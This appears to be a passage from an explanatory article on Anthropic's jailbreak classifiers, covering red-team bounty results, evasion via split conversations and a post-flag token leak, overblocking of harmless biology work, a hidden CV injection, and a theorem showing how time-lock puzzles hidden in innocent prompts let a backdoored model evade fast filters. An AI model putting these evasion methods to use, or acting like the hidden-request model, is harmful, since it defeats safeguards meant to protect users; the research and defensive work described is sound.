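An early prototype was very hard to break but refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's public chat service. In more than 3,000 estimated hours of testing, attackers submitted 113 reports, none of which contained answers to all ten target questions with at least half the detail that an unrestricted model gave. The more successful attackers mostly exploited the grading, for example by getting long answers that scored points without being very useful.

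One report at first appeared to contain answers to everything, but only because a fault in the code around the filter let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged an answer. Evtimov and colleagues warned about this sort of weakness in connecting code.

The developers then expanded the list of permitted content, adjusted the thresholds and used smaller classifiers. In automated tests on chemical weapons, the success rate of jailbreaks fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them. The classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, with a more noticeable rise for harmless questions about chemistry. They also increased computing by 23.7%.

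Even when attacks have a low average success rate, a single method may work on nearly every question. Developers call this a universal jailbreak. The 2025 paper reported that testers had found none, but Anthropic's later summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, says that a public bug bounty for the first generation produced one.

Another weakness of the first generation was that each classifier checked only half of the conversation, so an attacker could make the request and the answer each look harmless when read alone. Later versions therefore use a single classifier that evaluates the answer together with the request. Disguising the exchange also makes the protected model perform worse. Cunningham and colleagues found that two such attacks lowered its score on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%. They worry about the difference between the two results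 because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that lowers performance even less.

They compared computing cost and refusals across four designs, with the cost of their version of the first generation set at 100.

| Design | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
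| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probes | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The last design uses the probe described earlier. For the 5.5% of exchanges that the probe considers suspicious, the system combines the probe's score with that of an external classifier:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The combination works well because the probe and the classifier make less similar mistakes than two external classifiers do. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on this design. That is a lower rate than for the other three designs, but the difference may be chance because so few weaknesses were found. No tester found a universal jailbreak for this design, although experts outside the bounty programme found some for the plain cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort.

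Most of these measurements come from a company testing its own product. Cunningham and colleagues presented the peer-reviewed paper on the later designs at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026, but outsiders cannot check the refusal rates on private traffic.

### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Anthropic applied the same approach to Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. When a classifier flags a request, the system sends it to an older or less capable model. A filter can therefore return W(x) = C′(x), where C′ is the weaker model, instead of refusing with ⊥. The user still gets an answer, and an attacker who succeeds against C′ gains less.

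The classifiers described in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) deliberately flag some requests that are probably harmless, to create a "safety margin". An attacker who gets slightly past the boundary then reaches only those requests. Anthropic made the margin larger than in any earlier release, knowing that it would frustrate users.

Researchers at Amazon soon reported a way to bypass the cybersecurity filter. The US government imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. By the time the controls ended on 30 June, the company had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases. Those 18 days are one of the few public figures for how long it takes to patch such a filter, though the work had unusual priority. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic considers it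 "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

Biology was harder to filter precisely, and Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that beneficial and harmful work can require the same steps. Scientists who make a live vaccine must grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic snake venom. A malicious researcher can present those steps as ordinary medical work.

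The company spent several weeks rewriting the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, then retrained the classifier. In its tests, this reduced the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Questions about symptoms and laboratory results now usually reach Fable 5, but work in virology, toxicology and molecular design does not. A better description of the boundary could reduce mistakes on clearly harmless questions, but it could not distinguish between two researchers who need the same information for different purposes.

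Filters of this kind can also check text that the user did not write. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the classifiers on two later models examine files, search results and material from connected services. These classifiers look for forbidden subjects such as cyberattacks, so they might not flag a hidden sentence asking a recruiter's model to approve a CV.

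### A limit on filters faster than the model

Better training data would not necessarily make a fast filter reliable. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that some models accept hostile prompts that cannot be recognised by any filter much faster than the model.

Let G be a program that produces a wide variety of innocent prompts. By the theorem, if time-lock puzzles exist, then there are another program G′, about as fast as G, and a language model M′ that prompts from G′ can cause to produce harmful output. Any filter that runs significantly faster than M′ has almost equal true and false positive rates, so it cannot distinguish prompts by G′ from prompts by G.

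A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but slow to solve. In the version that Ball and colleagues use, the maker multiplies two secret prime numbers to get n, picks a number r, and asks for

r^(2^t) mod n,

the remainder when r^(2^t) is divided by n. Anyone without the primes has to start with r and square it t times, keeping only the remainder at each step.

With n = 5 × 11 = 55, r = 2 and t = 10, the ten squarings give 4, 16, 36, 31, 26, 16, 36, 31, 26 and 16. Someone who knows the primes can replace the exponent 2¹⁰ = 1,024 with 24, its remainder when divided by (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40. Calculating 2²⁴ mod 55 also gives 16, in fewer steps. In a real puzzle n has hundreds of digits and t might be a billion, so the maker needs a few thousand multiplications and the solver needs a billion. Cryptographers believe, but have not proved, that nobody can take a shortcut without the primes or save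 time by sharing the work among many computers.

G′ encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's solution as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits to anyone without the solution. G′ then hides the bits in an innocent prompt by using them to make choices that G would make at random. Suppose G flips one coin to choose between "poem" and "story", and another to choose between "sea" and "forest". A request for a story about the sea can then stand for the bits 1 and 0. A longer prompt contains enough choices to hide the whole message. M′ recovers the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and obeys it.

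This limit applies even when attacks and benign prompts are almost completely distinct, unlike the limit based on total variation distance, which applies when they overlap. A filter with enough time could separate them by solving the puzzle, but a fast filter can't tell them apart.

### Why the speed gap matters

If the filter could run as long as M′, it could solve the puzzle and read the hidden request. With only a hundredth of that time, it would complete about a hundredth of the squarings, and the unfinished calculation would not reveal the key.

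In practice a filter usually has to be faster than the model, because a company does not want to pay for a second large model on every request. Ball and colleagues add that if a filter were as capable as the model, the company could use the filter instead. Someone would also have to check that the filter itself was safe. The theorem concerns filters without access to the model's internals, so in that respect it does not cover a probe like Anthropic's.

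The paper extends the result in two directions. If the model shares a secret key with the attacker, even a filter with far more computing time than the model may fail, as long as it cannot break the encryption. A purifier that rewrites prompts may also fail if the hidden message survives the rewriting. The proof of this second result relies on watermarks that withstand the purifier's edits. The watermark in the earlier study faded after a few rounds of rewriting, so a purifier that rewrites heavily may work better than one that makes small corrections.

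The main theorem shows that a model like M′ can exist, but not that ordinary models resemble it. M′ contains a procedure for finding hidden bits, solving the puzzle and acting on the result. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that this behaviour may be contrived, but argue that other weaknesses once looked equally artificial. In 2016, for example, an attacker used a supposedly theoretical flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain to steal more than $60 million. Such cases are a reason to take the result seriously, but they do not show that training would produce a procedure like the one in M′ by accident.

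The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee that a fast external filter will work for every model, but leaves open how well such a filter can protect a particular model. The theorem matters most to a company that rents a model from a supplier it doesn't trust, because a dishonest supplier could build something like M′ on purpose.
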